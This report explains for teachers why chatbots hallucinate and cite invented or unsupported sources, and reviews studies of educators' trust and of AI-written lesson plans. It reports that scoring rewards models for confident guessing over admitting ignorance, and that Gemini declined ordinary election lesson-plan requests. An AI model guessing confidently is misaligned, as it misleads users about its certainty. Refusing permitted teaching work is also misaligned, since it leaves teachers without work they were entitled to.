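# Trust and accuracy in chatbot answers for teachers

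## How chatbots answer teachers, and what it means to trust them

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that answer written questions in ordinary prose. Teachers ask them for facts, simpler explanations of hard ideas, lesson plans and comments on pupils' work. Some of the answers are wrong, and some have no source that anyone could find. Some researchers count how many answers are true and how many of the cited sources exist. Others study whether people believe an answer and what they then do with it. A teacher can easily have great faith in an inaccurate tool or ignore an accurate one.

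### How a model writes an answer

Each chatbot uses a large language model (LLM), a program that writes an answer piece by piece, predicting at each step what is likely to come next. Developers build the model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust it until its predictions fit the patterns in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, they refine it, often by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Neither stage gives the model a table of facts to look up. If a teacher asks when the French Revolution began, the model will produce 1789 because that year follows those words in a great many documents. The text has no such pattern for the birthday of a little-known academic, but a date is still the most likely kind of thing to come next, so the model produces one.

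Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) distinguishes hallucinations from human misinformation, arguing that nobody intends them and the program is unaware of being wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tried the birthday question on DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, using Adam Kalai's own date of birth and asking for a reply only if the model knew it. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation is statistical, and it holds even for training text without a single error in it. Picture a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible falsehoods, and someone who has to label each one. A language model can do this sorting, because it gives every sentence a probability, and one can call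 the likely sentences true and the rest false. A model that wrote hardly any falsehoods would therefore have to be a good sorter. But no rule connects a name to a birthday, and a sorter that has never met a particular fact can only guess. Roughly, then:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

The full inequality subtracts two corrections. One is small because each right date has 364 wrong rivals, the other because a pretrained model's probabilities roughly match the text it learned from. It follows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. (A model that always replied "I don't know" would escape the inequality, and would be useless.)

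Post-training can teach a model to hold back when it is unsure, and to some extent it does, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are scored discourages this. Most of the tests developers use to compare models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 of a point on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing always has the higher expected score. In *Where LLMs Fail*, Choi and Smith (2026) compare this for educators to a student under exam pressure who guesses rather than leaving a blank. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers often prefer a confident, fluent reply to a hedged one, which also discourages holding back.

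Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that no LLM can avoid hallucinating on every possible input. It also cites opposing evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. The proof matters less to teachers than it might seem, because it covers all possible questions and doesn't show how often LLMs hallucinate on ordinary ones.

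### Citations from memory and citations from a page

A model working from memory writes a reference the way it writes a date, by producing what is likely, so the author and title can be plausible but wrong. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in medical papers and asked the models to supply it without web search. In 55.4% of 24,518 replies, the title matched nothing in four large bibliographic indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%.

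The replies also got details of real papers wrong. When a reply named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal was right 97% of the time, but the author list was right only about half the time. The incorrect lists usually had the right first author followed by invented co-authors. One model, Claude Opus 4.8, declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its replies, but about a fifth of the references it did give were invented.

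These rates will not carry over directly to a teacher's request. Fifty of the 69 passages had already carried an invented reference in print, which may make them unusually hard, and the passages were about medicine, not teaching. Shao mentions a test on scientific topics with a settled consensus, in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of references. Invented references are hard to spot, however often they occur. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes them as correctly formatted, suited to their context and nearly indistinguishable from genuine references until someone looks them up.

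When a chatbot cites a retrieved page, it has run a web search, received a list of pages and attached the addresses of some of them to its answer. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, examined four chatbots using conversations donated by 613 people and a controlled run of 1,000 prompts. Nearly all the cited links came from the search results, and only 1–2% were invented. But users can't assume that a search took place. On the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Even after a search, at least 15 to 20% of the claims in the answers matched nothing in the retrieved pages and presumably came from memory.

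*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found a higher rate of invented links, 3–13%, among somewhat older models with search. The researchers looked up every dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive held a copy, the page had once existed and a teacher could still read it there. If it held none, they counted the link as invented, which would also include any real page the archive never saved.

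A working link may still be an unsupported citation, one to a real work that does not say what the answer claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports on research questions and compared each claim with the page cited for it. For the leading models, more than 94% of links opened and over 80% led to a page on the right topic. The page supported the claim in only 39–77% of cases, depending on the model. An AI judge, calibrated against human review, made the comparisons and marked uncertain cases as failures, so the true rates of support may be somewhat higher.

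### One question through a grounded tool

A grounded tool is a chatbot that answers from a chosen collection of documents, often written by experts, such as textbooks or an official curriculum. It is usually built with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first finds relevant passages and the model then writes an answer from them. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built such a system and traced its mistakes to the steps that caused them. One of their test questions, which a geography teacher might ask, was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons.

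Before anyone asks a question, the builders split the documents into passages and index each one as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A passage that is too long mixes several topics, while one that is too short or cut in the wrong place can lose its subject. Here, the sentence with the answer, about the Pacific Ocean where 60% of the world's typhoons form, ended up in a passage that included the words "the country" but not the name of the Philippines.

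The tool turns the question into numbers in the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest. The Pacific passage scored too low to be retrieved. The tool retrieved a more general one about location and natural disasters instead, and gave the country's geographical location, climate and topography as the causes. A teacher could read that answer, find nothing false in it, and never learn that the documents contained something better. Retrieval can also be only partly successful, as when a question concerns two things and all the retrieved passages cover only one of them.

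In many tools, a second model then reranks the fetched passages and passes on only the best few. When one system was asked which of two defendants received the longer sentence, the passage recording an eight-year sentence ranked too low to be passed on, so the system named the defendant who had received four years.

The LLM then writes an answer using the question and the remaining passages, and it can still make the usual LLM errors. It may misread a passage or mix in material from its training. It may also make a claim when the documents lack the relevant information. In one case, the documents contained nothing about whether a company had raised money in December 2018, but the answer stated that it had not.

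Last, the tool attaches links to the passages. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes a tutor for business students at the University of Lethbridge in Canada that goes through all these steps. In an audit of ten requests, every citation led to its source, but four answers missed evidence in the course material, two contradicted the source and one had only partial support. The developers picked the ten requests to diagnose faults, so the tutor's usual failure rate can't be estimated from these seven faulty answers. The interface also displays a relevance score, which measures how well a passage matches the question, not whether the explanation is right. A hurried reader could easily mistake it for a confidence score.

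Errors can also come from the documents themselves. Shao recounts that in February 2025, Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers and presented it as fact.

### Chatbot, textbook, grounded tool

An open chatbot is a general-purpose assistant that nobody has restricted to a chosen set of documents. With search switched on, it retrieves pages and writes from them, as a grounded tool does, but the grounded tool searches documents that someone has chosen for it, such as a national curriculum. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube were the most frequent sites in the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received.

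A third option is to read the curriculum directly, which exposes a teacher only to the errors already in the document. A grounded tool quickly answers the teacher's exact question, but it can add errors during splitting, retrieval, reranking and writing. It is therefore not equivalent to the curriculum with a search box, though people sometimes talk as if it were. Choi and Smith, who give Claude for Teachers as an example of a tool that retrieves standards-aligned content, accept that grounding can reduce factual errors but warn that the model may still produce a plausible answer when it is uncertain. Experiments are needed to determine how much grounding helps in practice.

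### Trust and reliance

In this field, trust is a person's belief that a source is competent and honest, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is what the person does with an answer, such as adopting, changing or rejecting it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice, 20 of them with novices, and treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) instead emphasises trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone, but also uses "reliance" to mean acting on the advice.

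Reliance can fail in two directions. Over-reliance is accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. Suppose a teacher puts 100 questions to a chatbot, which gets 90 right and 10 wrong, and the teacher sorts the answers like this:

| | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Over-reliance is 8 in 10, and under-reliance is 10 in 90, or about 1 in 9. This teacher accepts 89% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so the decision to accept hardly depends on whether an answer is right. Reporting only that 80 of the 88 accepted answers were right would be accurate but would hide this problem. Accepting every answer unread would have given the teacher ten more right answers and two more wrong ones.

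These rates don't distinguish trust from agreement. If the teacher already knew the 80 right answers, accepting them shows only that the teacher agreed with the chatbot. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people therefore give their own answer before they see the AI's advice, so the researchers can count how often they then switch to a right answer or a wrong one.

If the same teacher filled in a questionnaire, they might give the chatbot 6 out of 7 for trust. The score could be the same whether the chatbot's results were those in the table above or included 50 wrong answers, because nobody checked the answers against the facts to produce it. The score describes the teacher, and it is not even a strong guide to what the teacher will do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a scale of trust and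 intention to believe correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's advice, which leaves about four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. People may rate a system highly because it agrees with them, and they may have to use one they distrust.

### Expertise, integrity, benevolence

People who cannot test a claim tend to judge whoever makes it. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) study how the public sees chatbots as sources of scientific information. In *AI talking science*, they divide this judgement into expertise (whether the source knows the subject), integrity (whether it is honest) and benevolence (whether it means well by the people it informs). They treat the credibility of the information, or whether people judge the content itself to be true, as separate. Older work uses two criteria. In *College Students' Credibility Assessments of GenAI-Generated Information for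 Academic Tasks*, an interview study with 25 US students in 2023, Choi, Bak and colleagues use expertise and a broader "trustworthiness" that includes the source's goodness and morality.

People need knowledge of a field to judge the content of a claim, but they can start judging its source from cues such as academic credentials. For someone with limited knowledge, judging the source is often the only feasible check. Teachers know their pupils and usually their subject, but nobody with a full timetable can read every study behind a claim about phonics or homework and recheck the statistics. They depend on others, such as textbook authors or curriculum bodies, to have done this, and they decide whom to trust based on expertise, integrity and benevolence.

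Expertise, integrity and benevolence are awkward grounds for trusting a chatbot. Fluent prose and a tidy list of references look like expertise, and the students in the interviews used cues such as tone and model version. Shao suspects that an authoritative tone makes hallucinations persuasive, but says the idea still needs testing. Integrity and benevolence are harder to apply, since a program that predicts text has no good or ill will toward anyone. A teacher who rates a chatbot on them may be thinking of the company behind it, or may hold what Greussing and colleagues call the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more objective than people because they lack human biases. With a grounded tool, the cues point to the experts who wrote the source documents, although those experts did not write the answer itself.

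## What educators say about the reliability of AI answers

For *Don't Forget the Teachers*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025) interviewed 23 educators between November 2023 and February 2024 about the harm that LLMs might do in schools. Twelve were teachers, and most of the rest were instructional support staff, guidance counsellors or administrators. The researchers also interviewed six people whose organisations build LLM products for education. All but two of the 29 interviewees worked in the US. The researchers found educators through their professional contacts and mailing lists, then asked participants to suggest colleagues with different views. Even so, 14 of the 23 educators had a positive opinion of LLMs, three had a negative one, and only one had never used them.

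### Noticing errors and worrying about them

Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and started with an open question about any concerns. If an educator did not bring up hallucination, the interviewer asked about it directly. One researcher then rated each educator's concern as higher or lower. Few educators had stated a level explicitly, so the researcher mostly judged it by how the problem had changed, or would change, their use of LLMs. For example, the comment "I think I would just work around it", about biased output, counted as lower concern.

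The educators had more first-hand experience of hallucination than of any other harm. Ten of the 23 had noticed one, but Harvey and colleagues concluded that this did not seem to translate directly into greater concern. The paper lists participants by code number, so the two groups can be compared. Of the ten who had noticed a hallucination, six (60%) had higher concern and four did not. Of the other 13, five (38%) had higher concern. If noticing a hallucination had no effect on concern, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would still appear by chance about 27% of the time. The sample is too small to establish or rule out a sizeable effect.

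The educators thought they could handle hallucination, and they had more concrete ideas for dealing with it than for any other harm. Most of these ideas were of two kinds. Many educators used LLMs only to produce fixed material, such as a lesson plan or a worksheet, which they could review before pupils saw it. "We always double check," said one, who expected errors from the start. Others let pupils use LLMs directly but taught them to fact-check the answers.

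Both defences need a teacher, and the educators worried most about pupils using LLMs without one. One described pupils going home, reading a misconception on ChatGPT and believing it because "the computer said it", which undid work from the classroom. Similarly, the educators were fairly confident about discussing biased output with a class, but much less confident about a program that might produce it when they were not there to correct it.

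The products' developers also knew about hallucination, and five of the six acknowledged that they could not guarantee output free of it. Two used retrieval or a second model to check answers. Four reduced the risk to pupils by using LLMs only to write material that a person would review before release. Developers and teachers therefore both relied on human review, but each knew only a limited amount about how well the other was doing it.

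Fifteen of these 23 educators raised, without prompting, the possibility that LLMs would hold back pupils' learning, especially their critical thinking, and this worried the group more than hallucination did. A teacher can correct a wrong date on a worksheet, and such errors are familiar from textbooks and websites, but it is harder to know how to help pupils who have stopped thinking for themselves.

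People can also worry about accuracy without having seen any errors. Yunus, Gay and Lee (2025), in *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness*, surveyed 20 vocational lecturers in Singapore before building a chatbot with them. The lecturers named accuracy and trustworthiness as essential qualities and saw inaccuracy and over-reliance as the main risks. Their average rating for previous experience with AI teaching tools was only 1.5 out of 5, so their concern presumably came mostly from what they had heard.

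More experienced users described similar concerns in more detail. Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Relief or displacement?*, interviewed 22 teachers in spring 2025 in a large US school district that had adopted MagicSchool AI, a platform that produces lesson materials and other text for teachers. A social studies teacher complained that ChatGPT gave "lots of wrong dates" and called it "just a majority source" rather than a trusted one. "Majority source" is a good lay description of how an LLM writes. A literacy teacher who worried about fake news said "it's almost a hundred percent fact check before I post anything".

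Both of these teachers used AI about once a month. Of the 17 teachers whose frequency of use the researchers recorded, 12 used it daily or a few times a week, so they would have had far more answers to check. Not everyone was cautious from the start. A science teacher who used AI several times a week wanted pupils to learn early not to trust it blindly, and admitted learning this only recently, at 44.

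### Useful and distrusted at the same time

In *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that people who distrust a chatbot don't necessarily avoid it. They surveyed instructors at one US university in March 2024, inviting about 1,000 people and analysing 178 complete responses. The instructors rated their agreement with 12 statements, six written to measure trust and six to measure distrust.

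The researchers tested whether distrust is simply the absence of trust using factor analysis, a method for finding sets of answers that rise and fall together. The 12 ratings formed two sets, which matched the two lists, rather than the single scale expected if distrust were only a lack of trust. Instructors with high trust scores tended to have lower distrust scores, but some scored high on both.

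The trust and distrust lists are about different things, so an instructor who finds a chatbot handy for drafting but often wrong would agree with items on both without inconsistency. One trust statement was that AI can make instructors more efficient, and another was that the respondent felt excited about using it in courses, but none was about whether its answers are true. If trust means believing that a source is competent and honest, the trust scale is closer to a measure of enthusiasm. The distrust list did include concerns about the accuracy of AI content and about misinformation reaching students.

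Some instructors' distrust had little to do with errors they had seen. One forbade AI in class while reporting "no experience with it", and another wanted no AI in education at all but gave no reason. Lyu and colleagues call this blind distrust. For each teaching task in the survey, between 64% and 76% of the instructors had never used AI, so many of the ratings must reflect impressions of AI rather than experience of teaching with it.

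Students training to become teachers show the same mixture. Karlin, Stephany and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing beliefs*, studied 74 of them at universities in Los Angeles and Hawai'i. Over one summer, the students completed online modules on topics such as prompt writing and ethics, and tried ChatGPT 3.5, a 2022 model that is now long out of date. They then wrote about the dangers and opportunities of teachers using ChatGPT. The researchers sorted the answers into themes, and the most common limitation for teachers was misinformation, mentioned by 38 students (51%).

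This does not show that half of them distrust ChatGPT's facts. The question asked for dangers, so even people who were only mildly concerned had a reason to name one. The theme also combined misinformation with bias and covered more than either word suggests. One example the researchers give is an answer saying that ChatGPT's lesson plans do not take account of differences between students, which is a weakness in the plans rather than a factual error.

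Most of those who mentioned misinformation or bias were still open to using ChatGPT. When the researchers asked the 74 participants whether they planned to use it as teachers, 67 answered "yes" or "maybe", including at least 31 of the 38 who had mentioned these risks. Only 14 answered "yes" or "maybe" about letting pupils use it. Among those who would not allow it, only one gave distrust of the tool as the reason. The rest worried that pupils would stop thinking for themselves, as did the educators in Harvey and colleagues' interviews.

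### How many teachers use AI

We need surveys of representative samples, rather than interviews, to tell how common a view is. Several recent US surveys found that about 60% of schoolteachers use AI. The figure is 62% in Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) and 59% in a Gallup survey reported in Brenan's *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (2026). It was already about 60% in the 2024–25 school year, according to a study by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation (2025), reported in Ash's *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*. The research centre of the newspaper Education Week also found that use had held steady over the past year, according to Langreo's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026).

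Two other often-quoted figures are further from 60%. A 2023–24 survey by the research organisation RAND found that 25% of teachers used AI, according to CSBA's *Survey highlights how teachers and principals are using AI*, a summary by California's association of school boards. The survey also found less AI use in high-poverty schools than in low-poverty ones. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) reports the higher figure, which comes from a poll by TPT, an online marketplace for teaching materials.

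| Source | Period | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSBA, on RAND's survey | 2023–24 | US teachers of English, maths and science | AI tools for planning or teaching | 25% |
| Ash, on Gallup's survey | 2024–25 | Over 2,000 US teachers | An AI tool for work | About 60% (32% at least weekly) |
| Ipsos | April–May 2026 | 545 US teachers | AI to help with any work as a teacher | 62% |
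| Brenan, on Gallup's survey | Published October 2026 | US K–12 educators | AI tools in the last year | 59% |
| THE Journal, on TPT's poll | Published April 2026 | 11,500 educators worldwide | Generative AI tools in the classroom | 80% |

RAND's question was narrower than Gallup's, so the jump from 25% to 60% in one year probably overstates the growth. TPT's 80% includes 22% who had tried AI only once or twice, and its respondents included administrators and support staff. TPT is also an online marketplace, so the people who answer its poll may well use more online tools than other educators.

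None of these figures shows how many teachers trust what AI writes, because they count all users, whether they accept every answer or check every line. Ipsos's full public questionnaire has no question about whether teachers believe or check AI answers. Its only question about reliability concerns software that tries to detect students' AI-written work. Of all the teachers surveyed, 36% found such software reliable, 21% did not, and 42% had never used it.

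Ipsos came closest to measuring the accuracy of AI answers when it asked the 339 users whether AI had improved the quality of their teaching materials. Of these users, 16% said it had improved a lot, 56% a little, and 28% not at all. But a teacher could report an improvement because a worksheet was clearer and better laid out, without noticing that it contained a false statement.

The survey confirms on a larger scale that teachers are worried about AI's effect on pupils' thinking. In it, 54% said the statement "AI makes it harder for students to learn critical thinking skills" described their views extremely or very well. Only 9% thought AI's overall effect on schools was positive, although 62% had used it in their own work. Like the pre-service teachers, they seem to judge their own use of AI separately from pupils' use.

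### What checking consists of

Most teachers have had to work out for themselves how carefully to check AI answers. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports on a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public school teachers in February and March 2026, which covered ten tasks for which a teacher might use AI. Only 18% of the teachers had received written or official guidance on any of the tasks, 48% had only informal guidance, such as conversations or shared norms, and 34% had none. The Educator's *America's AI edge stops at the classroom door, study finds* (2026) reports that 54% of 694 US teachers surveyed by the American College of Education had received no training on using or managing AI at school. The college's interim head, Jodi Feikema, argued in the article that new teachers should learn how to check AI output and recognise invented information.

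Without a shared standard, teachers who say "I always check" can mean very different things. Some of the teachers who spoke to Dangol and colleagues reviewed AI text mainly for its tone. One reviewed whatever the tool generated because "you still want it to sound like you". Another edited test questions and feedback to match what the student was supposed to be working on. Both checks are sensible, but neither would reveal a wrong date, so a teacher could truthfully say that they review everything pupils receive without ever having looked up a fact.

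How many errors teachers can catch by reading also depends on what they already know. A history teacher may spot a wrong date for the French Revolution but might miss a wrong boiling point when covering a colleague's chemistry lesson. A media teacher in the same district said that ChatGPT helped "fill in the gap", especially when taking on new classes and having to learn the material quickly. A chatbot is probably most useful to teachers when the material is new to them, which is also when they are least able to catch its mistakes by reading. The only remedy is to check another source, which takes longer.

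Many of these teachers hoped to save time. In Ipsos's survey, 56% of AI users reported saving at least an hour a week, but the question did not specify whether to subtract time spent checking. One educator in Harvey and colleagues' study found that rewording ChatGPT's output was sometimes more work than writing from scratch. If looking up every claim also makes using the tool more work than writing from scratch, a busy teacher has to choose between checking less and giving up the tool.

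Checking a sample is a reasonable compromise. One of the university instructors in Lyu and colleagues' survey had asked ChatGPT to summarise census data for use in class, verified some of the results and concluded that it did a good job on many simple questions. The researchers present this as an example of "trust, but verify". It is better than not checking, but a small sample can easily miss errors. Suppose that one in twenty facts in a long document is wrong. Someone who checks ten at random has a 60% chance of finding no errors, and would need to check 59 to bring that chance below 5%. Sampling also only estimates how reliable the document is, and any errors outside the sample are still there when the class reads it.

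Teachers can't check a chatbot's answers beforehand when pupils talk to it directly, because it writes each reply during the conversation. Another teacher in Dangol and colleagues' study had pupils talk to chatbots playing historical figures, and suggested that they could ask Martin Luther King Jr. when he was born. King's birthday is well enough known to be a safe question, but pupils will also ask riskier ones. The only defence left is teaching pupils to check answers for themselves.

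Teachers also have reasons to overstate how carefully they check AI output. Several in Dangol and colleagues' study felt that others saw AI use as cheating or laziness. Pupils told one of them, "You're cheating", and another said that colleagues imagined AI users "just plugging in and using no thought". Teachers who face that accusation will naturally emphasise their careful review. In Karlin and colleagues' study, some future teachers feared that others would copy and paste lessons without reading them. They may be right, but very few people say they do this themselves, so interviewers who ask only about people's own habits will rarely hear about it.

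The interviews are good evidence of what teachers use AI for and what they think responsible use looks like. They also help explain choices that a count of users can't, such as why someone who plans lessons with ChatGPT would keep it away from pupils. But they are a poor measure of how many errors get through, because people can report only the errors they noticed. Ten educators told Harvey and colleagues about a hallucination, but that is the minimum number who encountered one, since others may have read one and believed it. Better checking would also raise the number of errors people report, even if the chatbot had not become any worse.

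The educator who said "we always double check" is not among those ten. The chatbot may have made no mistakes, or the double-checking may have missed them. An interview can't distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment can, by giving people answers with known errors and counting how many they catch.

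## What chatbots produce when asked for lesson material

Researchers can study how many errors chatbots leave for teachers to catch by asking a chatbot for lesson material and grading the result, without relying on anyone's memory. The grade can measure factual accuracy (whether the statements are true) or teaching quality, which includes whether the activities make pupils think and suit the curriculum and the class. A large audit of civics lessons measured only teaching quality, although its subtitle asks whether we should trust AI-generated lesson plans.

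### 310 civics lessons

For *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for lesson plans on each of the 53 standards in Massachusetts's eighth-grade civics curriculum. In August 2024, they used ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Microsoft's Copilot (no version number given). The researchers had first asked ten local history teachers what they would type. Most suggested short, broad requests, and only two said they would follow up by asking for changes. The researchers therefore used two one-line prompts and kept the first reply. One prompt was "Write a lesson plan for" and the name of the standard, and the other asked for a "highly interactive" lesson. Gemini declined some requests, including ones about elections, which left 310 plans with 2,230 activities.

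The researchers then sorted the activities using Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of thinking skills from remembering to creating. They classified each activity by what pupils would have to do, because many activities with the instruction to "analyze" something only required pupils to explain it.

| Level | Example from the plans | Share of activities |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Say what you already know about elections | 45.3% |
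| Understand | Write a short reflection on checks and balances | 20.7% |
| Apply | Play an assigned role in a mock protest | 24.4% |
| Analyze | Examine how political cartoons portray civic and private life | 3.8% |
| Evaluate | Judge from documents how far Native Americans influenced US government | 1.4% |
| Create | Invent a conflict between federal and state constitutional protections | 4.4% |

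The first three levels, which educators call lower-order thinking, made up 90% of the activities. ChatGPT did somewhat better than the others at getting beyond recall, the lowest level, which accounted for 36% of its activities, compared with 49% for Copilot and 53% for Gemini. But most of the difference came from a larger share of "apply" activities rather than activities at the top three levels.

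About a third of the higher-order activities were optional homework or extension work. Gemini often ended a plan with a list of extension ideas, and 55 of its 65 extension activities (85%) reached the top three levels. This figure is slightly inflated because the researchers rated each list of options by its most demanding item. Across the three chatbots, only about 7% of activities for the lesson itself reached those levels. A class that skipped the optional parts of Gemini's plans would miss nearly half of the plans' higher-order activities.

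Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson made little difference. Copilot's plans barely changed. In Gemini's plans, the share of "remember" activities fell from 61% to 43%, but the share of "create" activities also fell slightly, from 9% to 8%, so pupils would have more to do without having to think much harder.

The second part of the audit looked for multicultural content, such as voting rights or the experiences of marginalised groups. The researchers used a four-level scale by the education scholar James Banks. At the first level, a lesson mentions notable individuals, and at the second it adds diverse material without changing the main story. At the third, pupils see events from the perspective of excluded groups, and at the fourth they act on a social problem. About 94% of activities had no multicultural content. Nearly all the rest were at the second level, with one at the third and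 none at the fourth.

News coverage gave much higher figures for the same plans. Klein (2025), in *Why AI May Not Be Ready to Write Your Lesson Plans*, reports that 23% to 27% of the plans, depending on the chatbot, had some multicultural content. Both sets of figures can be right, because a plan averaged about seven activities and counted if only one had such content. Torrey Trust told Klein that even these figures might be too high for other states, because the content appeared almost entirely in lessons on standards about diverse groups, which Massachusetts emphasises more than many states do.

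The researchers did not grade any lessons by teachers, so their results don't show that chatbots plan worse civics lessons than teachers do. They cite older research in which first-year teachers often set objectives at the lowest level of Bloom's taxonomy, and other research that rated many plans from online marketplaces as low to moderate in quality. The method also counts a brief warm-up and a long debate as one activity each, so 45% of activities need not mean 45% of class time. Some recall is normal in a lesson that introduces a new topic. Still, nine in ten activities were lower-order across 53 different standards, so a teacher who uses the plans unchanged will give pupils little practice in forming and defending a view, which is much of the point of civics. Robert Maloy, another of the researchers, told Klein that pupils would in effect be getting a conventional textbook in another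 form.

Trust and colleagues did not check whether the plans were factually correct, and some of the faults they found were omissions, which checking a plan's statements would not reveal. One ChatGPT plan, meant to teach how the law protects people from discrimination by race, gender or disability, left out the main disability rights law, the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, and every landmark Supreme Court case on these rights.

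### 60 biology lessons

For the German study *Lesson planning with ChatGPT for inquiry-based biology instruction*, Großmann, Koberstein-Schwarz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 60 biology lesson plans and graded them for accuracy and teaching quality. The plans covered four topics, such as ecology, and five scientific practices, such as microscopy and experimenting. The researchers define an inquiry-based lesson as one in which pupils learn how scientists find things out. A lesson on an experiment with plants, for example, should teach pupils something about experiments, such as why one needs a control, as well as about plants.

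The researchers scored each plan on ten criteria. Agreement between raters was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is respectable for judgements of this kind. Of the 60 plans, 22 scored less than half of the possible points, 33 scored between half and three quarters, and only five scored three quarters or more. The plans were particularly strong on content accuracy. They were weak at addressing pupils' existing ideas about scientific inquiry, and many shifted from teaching inquiry to teaching biological facts.

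A lesson plan can be accurate and still not do what the teacher wanted. A well-designed plan can also contain an error, such as a wrong date in a debate, that takes a minute to correct. Poor design takes longer to fix because the teacher has to replace the activities. Anyone with a good reference book can check a date, but it takes someone who knows how to teach science to notice that a lesson on experiments has turned into a lesson on photosynthesis.

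The prompts may partly explain the weak results in the civics audit, since neither mentioned higher-order thinking. Trust suggests asking for the highest levels of Bloom's taxonomy by name. The prompts are a less convincing explanation for the biology plans. Großmann and colleagues had asked for inquiry-based lessons, and they describe the drift towards facts as a discrepancy between their prompts and what ChatGPT wrote. Better prompts may help, but teachers still have to check the plan against what they asked for.

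### True facts, missing sources and wrong diagrams

Teachers also use chatbots to make things for pupils to look at or play with. For *Beyond Text*, Tseng, Lam and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in November 2024 for 12 New York City educators, ten from schools and two from museums. All described themselves as novices with LLMs. They used Claude 3.5, which can work with images as well as text, and can write small interactive programs and run them beside the conversation. In 45 minutes of building, the educators made 23 projects, including a game about human organs and an interactive map of floods in New York.

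One of the researchers later checked all the interactive material for accuracy and found that the facts, on subjects such as animals, nutrition and the planets, were correct. The researchers don't say how many facts there were, so an error rate can't be calculated, but the result agrees with the German finding from the same period.

Several diagrams in physics and mathematics were wrong. Some showed gravity and the normal force (the push of a surface on an object resting on it) in the wrong directions. A number line for a "greater than" inequality lacked the open circle that shows the end point is excluded. An open circle at 3 distinguishes x > 3 from x ≥ 3, so a pupil who copied the diagram could learn the wrong rule even with a correct sentence beside it. In one animation, dominoes fell one after another without touching. The primary STEM teacher who made it thought pupils could learn from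 finding the mistake and correcting the prompt. That would work well for the dominoes, where the error is visible, but less well for a force arrow in a topic the class has only just met.

The model also made tables and graphs of data, but cited a source in only one case. Two educators said that pupils would need references to check the facts or read further. Others did not notice that sources were missing. A middle-school science teacher praised Claude for giving pupils "actual reliable data", and realised it had no sources only when a researcher asked how she knew it was reliable. Given the results of the accuracy check, she was probably right about the data, but she could not have known that from the display. Tseng and colleagues warn that a polished chart can look precise even when its numbers are not real.

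### Minecraft and circles

Some bad suggestions contain no false statements. *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* (Aniefuna, November 2026) describes a chatbot that recommended the video game Minecraft for a lesson on circles, radius and diameter. Minecraft is popular with pupils, but its world is made of square blocks and has no true circles. Aniefuna calls the suggestion a hallucination, but strictly it is just a poorly chosen example, unless the chatbot also claimed that Minecraft contains true circles. A teacher who noticed the problem might still be able to use the example, because players build rough circles from blocks and a class could discuss why these are only approximations.

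*Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?* (Walkington, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven US middle-school maths teachers used ChatGPT to rewrite problems from their curriculum around pupils' interests, such as sport or food. They used 558 prompts to produce 143 problems, averaging about four prompts and four minutes per problem. The researchers recorded the sessions and sorted the 415 follow-up prompts by purpose, which gives an unusually direct view of what teachers correct.

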